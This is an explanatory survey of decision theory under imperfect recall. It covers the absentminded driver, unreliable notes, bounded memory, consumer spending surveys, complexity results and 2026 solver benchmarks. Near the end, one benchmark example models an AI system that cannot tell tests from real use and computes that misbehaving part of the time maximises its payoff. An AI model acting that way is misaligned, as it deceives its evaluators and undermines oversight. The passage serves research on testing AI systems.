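Changing the plan partway through requires even more memory. If the agent sees heads and decides to go on and name heads after all, the change helps only if he still remembers it when he names a side. But then he can infer how the coin fell from the rule he is following, because the original rule means tails and the new one means heads. Halpern made this point in *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*. An agent who can remember a change of plan can distinguish two cases that the tree represents as indistinguishable to him.

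The temptation in the coin problem therefore involves a hidden note. If he will forget a change of mind before the naming point, he should stop as planned. If he will remember it, he can plan from the start to adopt the rule "name heads" on seeing heads and "name tails" on seeing tails, and he averages 3. Either way, he has no reason to depart from the best plan that his memory allows.

Remembering a change of plan would help the driver in the same way. He could set off with the rule "continue, and from then on leave". At the second exit he would be following "leave", so he would get home every time. When Piccione and Rubinstein let the driver reset his rule at an exit, he carries the new rule to the next one, so something must prevent him from using it as a sign that he has already passed an exit. In their version with two keys, the replacement program must use one probability throughout.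 Otherwise, he could press N to drive on now and install a program that always leaves.

Halpern and Moses, in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, describe a way to make such assumptions explicit. The tree represents only the structure of the problem. A separate local state records what the agent knows, which may include the rules it has used so far, and the agent's behaviour depends on that state. Halpern and Pass instead keep the information sets and ask which changes of rule to allow. In their main definition, agents commit to a rule at the start and consider only alternatives that treat all points in an information set alike, which rules out the switch after heads. For agents that can reconsider along the way, Halpern and Pass analyse a different game derived from the original.

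## Notes that are lost, out of date or costly

The driver who moves a coin between pockets always gets home, but only because the coin stays where he puts it. Suppose instead that he sticks a slip of paper to the dashboard when he passes an exit, and that the slip may blow out of the window before he reaches the next exit. If he sees the slip, he knows he is at the second exit and turns off. If he doesn't, he is either at the first exit or at the second with the slip gone, just as an agent that opens an empty notebook may not have written anything yet or may have lost its notes.

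### A slip that may blow away

Let *q* be the probability that the slip survives to the second exit, and *p* the probability that he continues when he sees no slip. For now, writing is free. He reaches the second exit with probability *p*. There he gets 4 if the slip has survived and 4 − 3*p* on average if it hasn't, so the plan pays

*p*[4*q* + (1 − *q*)(4 − 3*p*)] = 4*p* − 3(1 − *q*)*p*².

The slope is 4 − 6(1 − *q*)*p*, which falls to zero at *p* = 2/(3(1 − *q*)). When *q* is 1/3 or more, this value of *p* is at least 1, so he does best to always continue when he sees no slip, and his payoff is 1 + 3*q*.

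When he reconsiders his whole rule at an exit without a slip, he counts the loss at the second exit once too often, as he did before he had notes. The loss now arises only on trips where the slip has gone. Scaled to a single trip, the slope he works with is

4 − 6(1 − *q*)*p* − 3(1 − *q*)*p* = 4 − 9(1 − *q*)*p*,

and the time-consistent probability is therefore 4/(9(1 − *q*)), or 1 if that is smaller.

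| Chance that the slip survives | Planned probability of continuing without a slip | Planned payoff | Time-consistent probability | Its payoff seen from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| 1/4 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 0.59 | 1.58 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.89 | 2.37 |
| 5/9 | 1 | 2.67 | 1 | 2.67 |
| 9/10 | 1 | 3.7 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Randomising stops being useful once the note's chance of surviving, *q*, reaches 1/3. At that point, a driver who relies on the note alone gets home on a third of his trips and, unlike one who tosses a coin at each exit, never turns off too early.

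The conflict between plan and choice lasts until *q* = 5/9. At *q* = 1/2, for example, he plans always to continue when he sees no slip. But on reaching such an exit, he thinks it is the first with probability 2/3, and he would rather continue with probability 5/6. At *q* = 5/9 he no longer wants to change his plan, although 4 in every 13 exits where he sees no slip are still second exits. His memory is still imperfect, and Kline's condition for plan and choice to agree whatever the payoffs still fails, but with these payoffs his remaining doubt is too small to change his choice.

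If the driver can't toss a coin, the conflict disappears at a lower value of *q*. Suppose he always continues when he sees no slip. Then for each time he reaches the first exit and sees no slip, he reaches the second exit and sees no slip 1 − *q* times on average. Leaving is therefore worth 4(1 − *q*), and continuing is worth (1 + 3*q*) + (1 − *q*), or 2 + 2*q*. The two are equal at *q* = 1/3, and continuing is worth more when *q* is higher.

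These thresholds depend on how bad it is to miss the second exit. If the motel is worth 0 instead of 1, randomising helps up to *q* = 1/2 and the conflict lasts up to *q* = 2/3. If driving on ends in an accident worth −36, the two thresholds are 0.95 and about 0.97.

Better notes have increasing returns. Raising *q* from 0 to 1/4 adds 0.44 to the planned payoff, while raising it from 3/4 to 1 adds 0.75. To get the full benefit, the driver also has to change what he does when he sees no slip. If he still continues with probability 2/3, as he did before he had notes, even a perfect slip brings him only 8/3, because he leaves at the first exit on a third of his trips.

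### When a small chance of loss is enough

The driver gains from a note with any chance of surviving, but the agent who sees a coin fall and later has to name the side needs a more reliable one. Stopping is still worth 2 to him, and naming the right side 3. Suppose he marks the paper only after heads and names tails if he finds it blank. If the mark survives with probability *q*, going on after heads is worth 3*q*. He gains by going on only if *q* is above 2/3; otherwise he can do no better than stop after heads, as he would with no paper.

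The agent's conflict also remains for any *q* below 1, when the mark might be lost. After seeing heads, he wants the instruction for a blank paper to be "name heads", since a blank paper on this run could only mean a lost mark. That would pay 3 instead of 3*q*. But on runs where the coin fell tails, it would make him name the wrong side. Whatever he plans to do with a blank paper, seeing one of the two sides will make him want to change the plan, or to go on where he had planned to stop, so no rule is time-consistent.

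### Yesterday's slip

A note can also be present when it shouldn't be. Suppose that true slips always survive, but with probability *f* a slip from an earlier trip is still on the dashboard when the driver reaches the first exit. If he sees no slip, he must be at the first exit, and he continues. If he sees one, he could be at either exit.

Suppose he leaves whenever he sees a slip. He gets home unless there is an old slip at the first exit, so his average payoff is 4(1 − *f*). Once *f* exceeds 2/3, this is worse than the 4/3 he could get with no notes. A small risk of an old slip also lowers his average payoff slightly more than an equal risk of a lost one, because leaving too early takes him to the disastrous area and overshooting takes him only to the motel. An old slip on one trip in ten lowers the average from 4 to 3.6, and a lost slip on one trip in ten lowers it to 3.7.

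He can do better by sometimes ignoring a slip. Let *p* now be the probability that he continues when he sees one. He reaches the second exit with probability 1 − *f* + *fp*, and is worth 4 − 3*p* on average once there:

(1 − *f* + *fp*)(4 − 3*p*).

The slope is 7*f* − 3 − 6*fp*. His best response is therefore to continue with probability

*p* = (7*f* − 3)/(6*f*),

or to leave every time if *f* is at most 3/7.

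| Chance of an old slip at the first exit | Payoff if he leaves on every slip | Best probability of continuing on a slip | Payoff with the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3/7 | 2.29 | 0 | 2.29 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.17 | 2.04 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.42 | 1.68 |
| 9/10 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

This is the formula for resetting a rule at an exit, with *f* in place of *a*. In both cases the driver chooses a rule for someone who starts at the first exit with a given probability and at the second otherwise. With old slips, where he sees his first one is a matter of chance, so that probability doesn't depend on his rule. It did depend on his rule when he had no notes, which is why the formula gave him the wrong answer in that case.

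Above *f* = 3/7, the conflict returns. If he sees a slip, he may already have ignored one at the first exit, and he now wants to continue with only half the planned probability. If he sees no slip, he knows that the next one will be genuine and wants to leave when he sees it. These two preferences never agree when *f* is between 3/7 and 1, so no rule is time-consistent in that range. At *f* = 3/7 or below, leaving on every slip satisfies both preferences.

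Lost and stale slips fit in an ordinary decision tree, where a chance move removes or leaves a slip and the driver sees the result. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a kind of doubt that does not fit in such a tree. Their driver would recognise the first exit if he were there, but at the second he thinks there is a 10% chance that he is at the first. An old slip can produce the same doubt at the second exit, but the doubt is then justified because on some trips he does see a slip at the first.

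### Why a bad note can hurt only a careless reader

The planned payoff with old slips never falls below 4/3, even when nearly every trip starts with one, because the driver can plan to ignore them, just as he could ignore a reliable note. A driver who trusts every slip is not guaranteed this minimum.

The guarantee also holds only if he knows how often slips are stale. If he thinks one trip in ten starts with a stale slip, he will leave whenever he sees one and expect 3.6. If the true figure is eight in ten, he will get 0.8 on average. He could have had 1.33 by ignoring the slips, or about 1.50 by responding to them correctly. He could avoid the problem by dating each slip, if there is room on it.

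### What writing is worth paying for

Now suppose the driver has to buy his slips before setting off. The most he should pay per trip is the planned payoff with them minus 4/3. For slips that may blow away, this is

4*q*/(3(1 − *q*)) if *q* is at most 1/3, and 3*q* − 1/3 otherwise.

A slip that survives half the time is therefore worth 7/6.

The cost may instead fall on him at the exit, for example because he has to stop and find a pen. Let each slip cost him *c*, and suppose that slips always survive. One might expect him to economise by writing only some of the time. If he writes with probability *w* whenever he continues from an exit without a slip, his payoff is

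4*p* − 3(1 − *w*)*p*² − *cwp* − *cw*(1 − *w*)*p*².

For any fixed *p*, this curve bends upwards in *w*, so its highest point is at *w* = 0 or *w* = 1. If he writes half the time, he can't be sure which exit he is at when he finds no slip, and he sometimes pays for a second slip at an exit he should have taken. He should write every time if *c* is below 8/3, the value of a reliable note, and never otherwise.

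A cost can also keep him in a bad habit. When slips were free, time consistency ruled out every rule except writing and then leaving. Suppose he never writes and continues with probability 4/9. At an exit, he thinks the chance that it is the first is 9/13, and carrying on as before is worth 64/39, or about 1.64. Starting to write now is worth

(9/13)(4 − *c*) + (4/13)(1 − *c*) = 40/13 − *c*,

or about 3.08 − *c*. If *c* is more than about 1.44, he sees no reason to start, because he may already be at the second exit, where a slip is wasted. In the bar, he would have paid up to 2.67. Between those two costs, both writing and never writing are time-consistent, and he can settle on the worse one.

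Someone deciding whether to keep records may not yet know what the payoffs will be. For such cases, *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies the largest factor by which extra information could multiply the best planned payoff, over all nonnegative payoffs. It considers only problems without absentmindedness, such as the coin problem, where the factor is 2. A plan with perfect recall earns part of its payoff after heads and part after tails, and the forgetful agent can always secure the larger part by using the naming instruction that suits that side. A record is therefore never worth more to him than his average payoff without it, and even without knowing the payoffs, he can reject any record that costs more than that average. In general, deciding whether the factor reaches a given threshold is harder than the NP-complete problems, unless a standard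 conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### Consumers who lose count

Households face a similar choice about whether to keep track of their spending. Ameriks, Caplin and Leahy (2004) adapt the driver's problem to this choice in *The Absent-Minded Consumer*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They first checked how much people know about their spending by sending a survey in March 2003 to about 2,500 client households of the pension provider TIAA-CREF. They received 1,632 replies. These households were wealthier and better educated than average. The survey asked for a best estimate of 2002 spending in each of four categories, along with a low figure the household was 90% sure it had exceeded and a high figure it was 90% sure it had not.

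| Category | Average gap between high and low figures, as a share of spending |
|---|---|
| Food and drink at home | 45% |
| Clothing | 75% |
| Telephone | 43% |
| Credit cards, total | 52% |

The telephone figure is striking because the bill comes every month. People's true uncertainty may well be larger, since they usually give ranges that are too narrow.

Respondents also rated, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that their household regularly set budgets in advance and tracked its spending. Each extra point for budgeting was associated with a gap about 5% narrower for both food and clothing. Tracking spending was associated with narrower gaps for food, clothing and credit cards, but neither habit had a statistically clear link to the gap for the telephone. These are correlations, and people who budget may be more careful in other ways. Ameriks and colleagues argue that the true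 effect is probably larger, partly because people who feel unsure of their spending have more reason to start budgeting.

In their model, the consumer walks down a street of shops and orders a little in each, for delivery at home later. The delay prevents him from judging how much he has bought by how much he is enjoying it. At the start of each period he can pay a monitoring cost so that he always knows how many shops he has visited. If he does not pay, all the shops look alike to him, and he has to go home with the same probability from each. Like the driver in the bar, he commits to this probability before he sets out.

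His total spending is then random. When each order is very small, it follows an exponential distribution, which gives him nearly a one in ten chance of spending less than a tenth of his average. If such shortfalls hurt him enough, he protects himself by shopping for longer, and so spends more on average than someone who keeps count. The paper's term for this is "precautionary spending". It occurs when his relative risk aversion, a measure of how steeply the value of extra consumption falls as he consumes more, is above 1, as it is in most empirical estimates. At 1.5, the condition for his best plan implies that he spends about 46% more on average than an attentive consumer with the same wage. If monitoring his spending were free, he would always do it.

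The model predicts that people monitor least in their prosperous middle years, when a spending mistake is easiest to absorb. Retired people have more reason to keep track, because they gain less from unspent savings and cannot easily work to make up for overspending. The survey fits this prediction. Among 1,196 respondents, retired people scored about 0.6 points higher on budgeting and 0.36 higher on keeping track than people in full-time work, after allowing for age and financial assets. Ameriks and colleagues suggest that this closer attention could help explain why other studies find that consumption falls sharply at retirement. Their survey shows that retired people pay more attention, but it does not test whether paying attention makes people spend less.

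The model also gives a reason for using cash that is unrelated to willpower. A consumer can see roughly how much he has spent from what is left in his wallet, and he may run out before he overspends by much. The cash in his wallet works as a note that he updates with every purchase without extra effort, and he doesn't have this note when he pays by credit card. He might even pay for a device that stopped his purchases at a chosen total, because he would then know that he had reached that total.

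## Notes of limited size and where to spend memory

A driver heading for the second exit needs a note with only two values, such as a coin in the left or the right pocket. A driver heading for a later exit, such as Piccione and Rubinstein's seventeenth, needs a larger one. Suppose that leaving at exit 17 is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0. Without a note, a driver who continues at each exit with probability *p* leaves at exit 17 with probability *p*¹⁶(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 16/17, where it is only 0.022.

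### A counter that is too small

Suppose he has a dial with too few positions to count to 17. It starts at position 1. At every exit he reads it, and if he drives on he turns it to the next position, going back to 1 after the last. With two positions, the dial shows 1 at exit 17 and at every other odd-numbered exit. When it shows 2, he always continues. When it shows 1, he could be at any of nine exits, and to leave at exit 17 he has to continue at the first eight. His best chance of doing so is (8/9)⁸(1/9), or 0.043.

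In general, if *k* exits, including the seventeenth, share the same reading, he does best to continue with probability (*k* − 1)/*k* when he sees that reading.

| Positions on the dial | Exits with the same reading as exit 17 | Probability of continuing on that reading | Chance of leaving at exit 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no note) | 17 | 16/17 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.082 |
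| 8 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.148 |
| 16 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds one bit to the note. The first four bits together raise his chance by about 0.23, and the fifth raises it by 0.75, because only then does exit 17 have a reading to itself. (Seventeen positions would be enough for that.)

Turning the dial every time is not always the best use of it. Take sixteen positions again, and suppose that at each exit he moves the dial up with probability 16/17 and otherwise drives on without touching it. When the dial is at 16 and due to move up again, he leaves the motorway. He then leaves at exit 17 if exactly one of the first sixteen moves fails and the seventeenth succeeds, which has probability

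16 × (1/17) × (16/17)¹⁶ = 0.357.

So a counter that he deliberately makes unreliable beats the cycling counter, which gives 0.25. With two, four or eight positions, this way of making it unreliable does worse than cycling, even with the best probability of moving up.

### Summing up a stream of signals

A small note can also summarize evidence that arrives gradually. Hellman and Cover studied this problem in 1970, and Wilson returned to it in 2014. For example, an inspector has to judge whether a machine is sound or faulty. She tests it once a day, and each day there is some chance that she must give her verdict. Overnight she forgets everything except a note, which can take only a few values. Her rule has to specify the note's starting value, the new value for each combination of old value and test result, and the verdict for each value. She may choose the new value at random.

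*Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers* (Hu, 2022) describes Wilson's result for the case where the verdict is probably a long way off. Under the best rule, the inspector changes her note only on the strongest evidence of a fault or the strongest evidence of soundness, and ignores all other results even though they are informative. The note's possible values are ordered, and each change moves it one step up or down. This holds even if the strongest evidence of a fault is much stronger than the strongest evidence of soundness, although the probability of moving may then differ between the two directions.

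The inspector has no reason to depart from the rule when a mildly encouraging result comes in, even though it has her throw away evidence. To interpret her note, she compares how often the rule would bring her to that value if the machine were sound with how often it would if the machine were faulty. She multiplies her initial odds by the ratio of these frequencies to get her odds given the note. (In Hu's formula, each frequency is proportional to the expected number of days on which she reads that value, so she is counting visits, as a thirder does.) She then multiplies those odds by the strength of the new result.

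Each value of the note is the best one to carry forward for some range of odds. Hu shows, following Wilson, that under the best rule the inspector always writes a value whose range contains her current odds, and always gives the verdict that those odds favour, so she is willing to follow the rule every day. This result extends the modified multiself condition, under which a decision maker can't do better by changing her action at a single visit, from exits to notes. A weak result leaves the inspector's odds inside the range of the note she already has, so she doesn't change it. By the next morning she has forgotten the result and her odds are back where they were, so even a hundred weak results in the same direction may never change the note.

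The condition is necessary for the best rule but not sufficient, as in the driver's problem. It is also weaker than time consistency. If the dial has sixteen positions and cycles, the driver who reads 1 is at exit 1 with probability 2/3 and at exit 17 with probability 1/3. Leaving is worth 1/3, and continuing is worth (2/3)(1/2), also 1/3, so neither action is better. But if he could reset his rule for that reading, he would lower his probability of continuing from 1/2 to 1/4.

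### One failure that settles the matter

Hu works out a case in which the inspector can reach a verdict after a few tests. Suppose that a sound machine never fails a test and a faulty one fails half the time. One failure then proves that the machine is faulty, while each pass only doubles the odds that it is sound. If those odds start at 1 to 10 and both kinds of correct verdict are worth the same, the inspector should call the machine sound after four passes without a failure, when the odds reach 16 to 10. She needs six values to follow this rule exactly: "failed", "sound", and one each for zero, one, two and three passes.

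With only five values, she has one step too few. She could count three passes and then declare the machine sound, but the odds that it is sound would still be only 8 to 10. Hu proves that she does better to ignore some passes at random, much as the driver sometimes left his dial alone. If she has a 1% chance each day of having to give her verdict, then by Hu's formula she should ignore about 10% of passes with five values, 42% with four, and 72% with three.

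These rules treat a failure as final, which is right as long as a failure is conclusive. Suppose instead that a sound machine occasionally fails by accident, say in one test in a thousand. An inspector with complete records would let nine passes outweigh one failure. But if accidental failures are rare enough, the best rule for an inspector with a small note still sets the note to its lowest value after any failure and keeps it there, however many passes follow. Hu calls this information stubbornness. If she tests a sound machine for long enough, she will almost certainly end up convinced that it is faulty.

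This differs from Wilson's finding that the note moves one rung at a time because the two results take their limits in different orders. Wilson fixes how misleading the signals can be and then pushes the verdict further into the future, so a permanent mistake becomes very harmful. Hu fixes the chance of having to give the verdict and then makes accidental failures rarer, so it is no longer worth reserving one of the note's values for recovering from them.

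The best rule still ignores weak evidence in both settings. Hu adds a second kind of pass that is less informative than the first. If it carries almost no information, the best rule ignores it, however close the inspector is to a verdict. If it is nearly as informative as the first kind, she should count both. When she has too few values and has to slow down, she first ignores some of the weaker passes, and ignores stronger ones only once she is ignoring all the weaker ones.

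### When the world changes

In the inspector's problem, the machine never changes. Hellman and Cover proved that in a problem of this kind, each extra value the note can take strictly raises the best payoff. Monte and Said (2013), in *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*, show that this can fail when the facts change. In their example, a firm decides in every period whether to make a product. Demand is high or low, and with some probability it switches between periods. The firm's sales give it a signal of demand that is right with probability γ, and it wants to maximize its long-run average payoff.

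If the probability of a switch is at least γ(1 − γ), a firm that remembers only its latest signal does as well as one with complete records and unlimited powers of calculation, because old evidence goes stale. With γ = 0.9, that threshold is 9%. Even after an endless run of good sales, a fully informed firm in such a market would be at most 90% sure that demand is still high, and one bad signal would bring it down to even odds or below. So it would also act on its latest signal.

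Monte and Said also find the best rule for a three-value note, among rules that treat high and low demand alike and never move against a signal. Their conditions give the following results for γ = 0.9.

| Chance of a switch per period | Best use of three values |
|---|---|
| Below 4.1% | Move one step on each signal, but leave the top or bottom value only some of the time |
| 4.1% to 7.6% | Move one step on every signal |
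| 7.6% to 9% | Use only two values, although complete records would do better |
| 9% or more | Use only two values, which do as well as complete records |

In the first row, the firm randomises because demand is stable and one contrary signal is more likely to be noise than a sign that demand has changed. If demand switches 1% of the time, the firm should move away from an extreme value after about 48% of contrary signals.

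The third row is more surprising, because the firm would benefit from a better memory but has no use for a third value. A middle value makes the firm more cautious but delays its response when demand has switched, and here the delay loses more than the caution gains. A fourth value can still help. When the chance of a switch is between 7.6% and 8.2%, a note with four values does better than one with two, which does better than one that uses all three of its values. In that range, a firm that added values one at a time until the next brought no gain would stop at two and miss the gain from having four.

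The firm and the inspector know how little they will remember and plan for it. In *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2026) study agents who do not allow for their forgetting. These agents recall a random few of their past experiences and form beliefs as if they had had no others. Suppose an agent always takes the same action and recalls ten experiences on average. If an outcome occurs one time in a hundred, the agent will recall no instance of it about nine times out of ten, however long its history. It will tend to give the outcome too little weight, and its choices will keep varying with what it happens to recall. The inspector, by contrast, has allowed in advance for every history that could have led to her note. Fudenberg and colleagues use the model to explain why people underreact to large samples and why neutral reminders increase gym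 attendance, especially among people who seldom go.

### How much recall can be worth

The payoffs and the best notes differ across these examples. For a general measure, we can return to what Berker and colleagues call the value of recall, the agent's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. The definition doesn't specify which payoff to use. It could be the payoff of the best plan, or of the best or worst rule that passes some weaker test, such as action-optimality.

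For the best plan, the ratio is 1/0.022, or about 45, when the driver wants exit 17. For exit *n*, when *n* is large, it is about 2.7*n*, so the value of recall has no upper bound across all problems. The ratio can grow much faster, as it does for the forgetful Lenny, whose chance of success halves with every additional move.

Berker and colleagues trace the loss to two sources, absentmindedness and chance. To measure absentmindedness, they give each end of the tree an absentmindedness coefficient, based on the information sets that the path to that end visits more than once. For each action the path takes at such a set, they calculate the share of visits on which it takes that action and raise this share to the number of times it does so. The coefficient is the product of these results over all such sets. The path to exit 17 continues on 16 of its 17 visits and leaves on one, so its coefficient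 is (16/17)¹⁶(1/17). This is the highest probability with which the driver can reach that exit, so without chance moves the coefficient of the best end sets the limit on the ratio described earlier.

In the example for chance, an agent called Dory sees which of *n* equally likely options chance picks. She has to name the option immediately, then again after forgetting it. With perfect recall she always succeeds, and without it her chance is 1/*n*, so recall multiplies her chance of success by *n*. With several chance moves, the limit on this gain is a branching factor, which adds up the alternatives at a chance move and accounts for further moves below each one. When a problem has both sources of loss, the two limits multiply. An agent who had to name one of ten forgotten options and also find the seventeenth exit could be about 450 times more likely to succeed with perfect recall.

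The ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero if we use the worst rule that passes a weaker test. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, forgetting the first choice. Two lefts pay 1, right and then left pays 0.01, and anything else pays 0. Without recall, going left is always better at the second choice, so the agent goes left twice. With recall, it can plan to go right and then left, but to go right second if it ever finds that it went left first. It gets 0.01 and cannot gain by changing either part of the plan alone, so the value of recall by this measure is 0.01. Berker and colleagues regard this as a defect of the weaker tests, and the stricter requirement described earlier excludes such plans under perfect recall.

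### Dividing a limited amount of recall

An agent that can't remember everything has to choose what to remember. Berker and colleagues model this choice as splitting information sets. Each split divides one set into two that the agent can then tell apart. The agent may make a fixed number of splits, and they can only use information it once had.

Dory's choice is easy because any grouping works equally well. With three splits, she can sort the ten options into four groups and name one option from each, which gives her a chance of 4/10.

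Choosing the best splits becomes hard when an action can suit several facts. Suppose an agent sees which of thirty facts holds, forgets it, and must later pick an action. Each action is right for exactly three of the facts, and these triples overlap. With nine splits, the agent can sort the facts into ten groups. To be right every time, it must find ten actions that cover all thirty facts without overlapping. This is a standard NP-complete problem, exact cover by three-element sets, and Berker and colleagues use it to prove that choosing the best splits is NP-hard. Their result holds even if the agent can instantly find out how much it would earn with any given set of splits, because it would still have to find the right set to ask about.

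An agent with one bit of writing space cannot always make the split it needs. The driver heading for exit 17 needs only one split, between that exit and the other sixteen. A two-position dial gives him two readings, but it raises his chance of taking exit 17 only to 0.043, because he would have to know he was at exit 16 to set it correctly there. Dory can sort the options as she likes because she sees each one before she writes. An absentminded agent needs most of its memory to keep track of the intermediate counts, even those at which it takes the same action.

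In the detection problems of *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, by Tewolde and colleagues, an agent searches for hidden groups on a network or grid, as in the game Battleship, and remembers its hits but forgets its misses. A record of misses would help little in a short search but a good deal in a long one. Suppose one target is hidden among ten cells. With two shots, an agent that always picks the same cell has a 10% chance of a hit, and one that picks at random has a 19% chance. A record of misses would raise this only to 20%. With ten shots, an agent that picks at random finds the target 65% of the time, while an agent with a record always finds it.

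### Why planning without memory is hard

An agent with perfect recall can plan by working backwards. It finds the best action at each of its last information sets, then at the ones before, and never needs to reconsider a set. Without perfect recall, this fails because the best action at one set may depend on what the agent does at other sets or on other visits to the same set. The planner has to choose all the action probabilities together to maximise a polynomial.

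A decision problem can be hard to solve even if it has only one information set. For example, an absentminded host picks a guest from a list twice, using the same random rule each time, and gets 1 if the two picks are different people who know each other. If he remembered his first pick, he could always succeed. Without that memory, by a theorem of Motzkin and Straus from 1965, his best expected payoff is 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the size of the largest group on the list in which everybody knows everybody else. He can achieve this by choosing evenly among the members of such a group. A fast way to compute his best payoff would therefore also be a fast way to find *m*, which is another classic NP-hard problem.

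In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde and colleagues show that planning can be hard even in shallow game trees. Deciding whether any plan reaches a given payoff is NP-hard for trees only three moves deep with a single information set. It is also NP-hard without absentmindedness, for trees four moves deep with two actions at each set. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't fully remove the difficulty. Unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, no method can guarantee a payoff within any chosen margin of the best while its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem and the precision required.

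Among the weaker tests, the evidential test compares new rules for all visits to one set, and finding a rule that passes it is also NP-hard. A rule that passes the causal test, and so is action-optimal, is easier to find. No small change in such a rule's probabilities raises the planned payoff to first order. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the payoff, finds such a rule to moderate precision in reasonable time, but it may stop at one that is worse than the best rule.

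### Algorithms and benchmarks in 2026

One way to attack the full problem is to prove that no plan can do better than some figure, and then to lower the figure as far as possible. For the original driver, with payoffs 0, 4 and 1, the proof takes one line:

4/3 − (4*p* − 3*p*²) = 3(*p* − 2/3)².

A square is never negative, so no rule yields more than 4/3. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, apply this idea to any decision problem with imperfect recall. Their method searches for a proof built from sums of squares, starting with low-degree polynomials and then raising the degree. Each degree gives a convex problem of a type that standard software can handle, but the problems quickly become larger as the degree rises.

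Zheng and colleagues prove that the bounds always converge to the best planned payoff, and that for almost all payoffs they reach it after finitely many levels. Without absentmindedness, the bounds are exact at a level determined by the number of information sets. The first level is enough for a class of problems whose payoff bends downwards in a suitable sense, as the driver's does. The NP-hardness results still apply, so in other problems the level required may be too large to compute.

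In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde and colleagues gave up the guarantee and looked for action-optimal rules in much larger trees. They built what they describe as the first set of benchmarks for such problems. It has 61 instances, and the examples they report have up to 23 million decision points and endings. The set includes the detection problems, randomly generated trees, and problems in which someone tests an AI system before using it.

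In one of the testing problems, the system forgets earlier tests and cannot tell a test from real use. Misbehaving in real use gives it 10 and behaving well gives it 1, but misbehaving in a test ends the run with 0. Suppose that a first test takes place with probability 4/5 and, if the system passes, a second one does too with probability 4/5. If it behaves well with probability *g*, its expected payoff is

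(0.2 + 0.16*g* + 0.64*g*²)(10 − 9*g*).

The best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time (*g* ≈ 0.55), which gives a payoff of about 2.43. But the payoff also has a lower peak of 2 at *g* = 0, where the system always misbehaves. A method that starts with *g* below about 0.02 and changes it gradually, only in the direction that raises the payoff, will end at *g* = 0.

Regret matching, an algorithm from research on poker, did best overall. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much more the agent would have earned by switching to that action on a single visit instead of following its current random rule. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. A variant, RM+, resets negative totals to zero. Unlike gradient descent, neither requires choosing a step size, and one pass down the tree and one back up are enough to compute all the gains.

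The table compares RM+ with gradient descent and with Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes. Most runs had a four-hour limit.

| Problem and size of tree | Gurobi | Gradient descent | RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, 1,800 | 22.00 in 2 min 40 s | 22.00 in 0.06 s | 22.00 in 0.03 s |
| Testing, 13,000 | 10.38 in 4 min 21 s | 10.38 in 0.7 s | 10.38 in 1 s |
| Random, 42,000 | 0.69, unfinished | 0.55, unfinished | 0.65 in 5 min 56 s |
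| Testing, 540,000 | 6.41, unfinished | 8.54 in 48 s | 8.54 in 19 s |
| Testing, 4 million | no result | 14.01 in 45 min | 14.01 in 7 min |

Gurobi finished on 28% of the 61 instances, gradient descent on 72% and RM+ on 90%. RM+ also matched the highest payoff that any method found on about 70% of instances, compared with 44% for gradient descent. AMSGrad, a more elaborate version of gradient descent, finished most often, on 98%, but matched the highest payoff on only 61%. Tewolde and colleagues had also chosen the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad on each problem, while RM+ had no settings to tune.

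In the examples that Tewolde and colleagues report in detail, the faster methods found the best plan whenever Gurobi finished and could confirm it. But they do not always find the best plan. On the random tree with 42,000 points and two smaller random trees, Gurobi ran out of time but had already found a better plan than any of the faster methods. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching both settle on a rule whose payoff is an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible payoff.

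## When the writer and the reader of a note want different things

The driver wants to get home as much at the second exit as he did in the bar. He lacks only the knowledge of where he is, which a reliable note supplies. But people also abandon plans they remember well, because they want something else when the time comes, and notes do not prevent this. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) is the classic analysis of this kind of inconsistency.

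### Remembering a plan and no longer wanting it

Suppose an agent is present-biased, so that it counts immediate payoffs in full and halves all later ones. It can have 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after. Today it values these at 5 and 7.5, so it plans to wait for the 15. Tomorrow the 10 will count in full and the 15 will still count as 7.5, so the agent will take the 10.

A note reading "wait for the 15" would not help, because the agent has forgotten nothing. Even with perfect recall, an agent may depart from its plan if its preferences change.

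Strotz advised such an agent to plan consistently, by predicting what it will want later and choosing the best plan it will actually carry out. Here, that means accepting that it will take the 10. To get the 15, it would have to make itself unable to take the 10.

The model in *Language-based Games* (2013) covers remedies for both forgetting a plan and not wanting to carry it out. Alice, who may forget to take a book with her tomorrow, can leave it on top of her keys. The book then serves as a note, which works because she will still want to take the book when she sees it. Someone else buys a year's gym membership to make it more likely that he will go, since he may remember the gym every day and still prefer to stay at home.

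### Who bears the cost of writing

Even a useful note may go unwritten if the writer pays for it and someone else benefits. Let *c* be the cost of writing, *G* the gain to later selves, and *d* the weight that the writer gives to their payoffs. It writes only if

*dG* > *c*.

A planner who counted every self equally would want the note whenever *G* is above *c*, but the writer doesn't write it when *G* is between *c* and *c*/*d*. For example, if *c* is 1 and the writer counts later payoffs at half their value, the writer writes a note only if it brings its readers more than 2. If *d* is 0, the writer never writes a note, however much it would help them.

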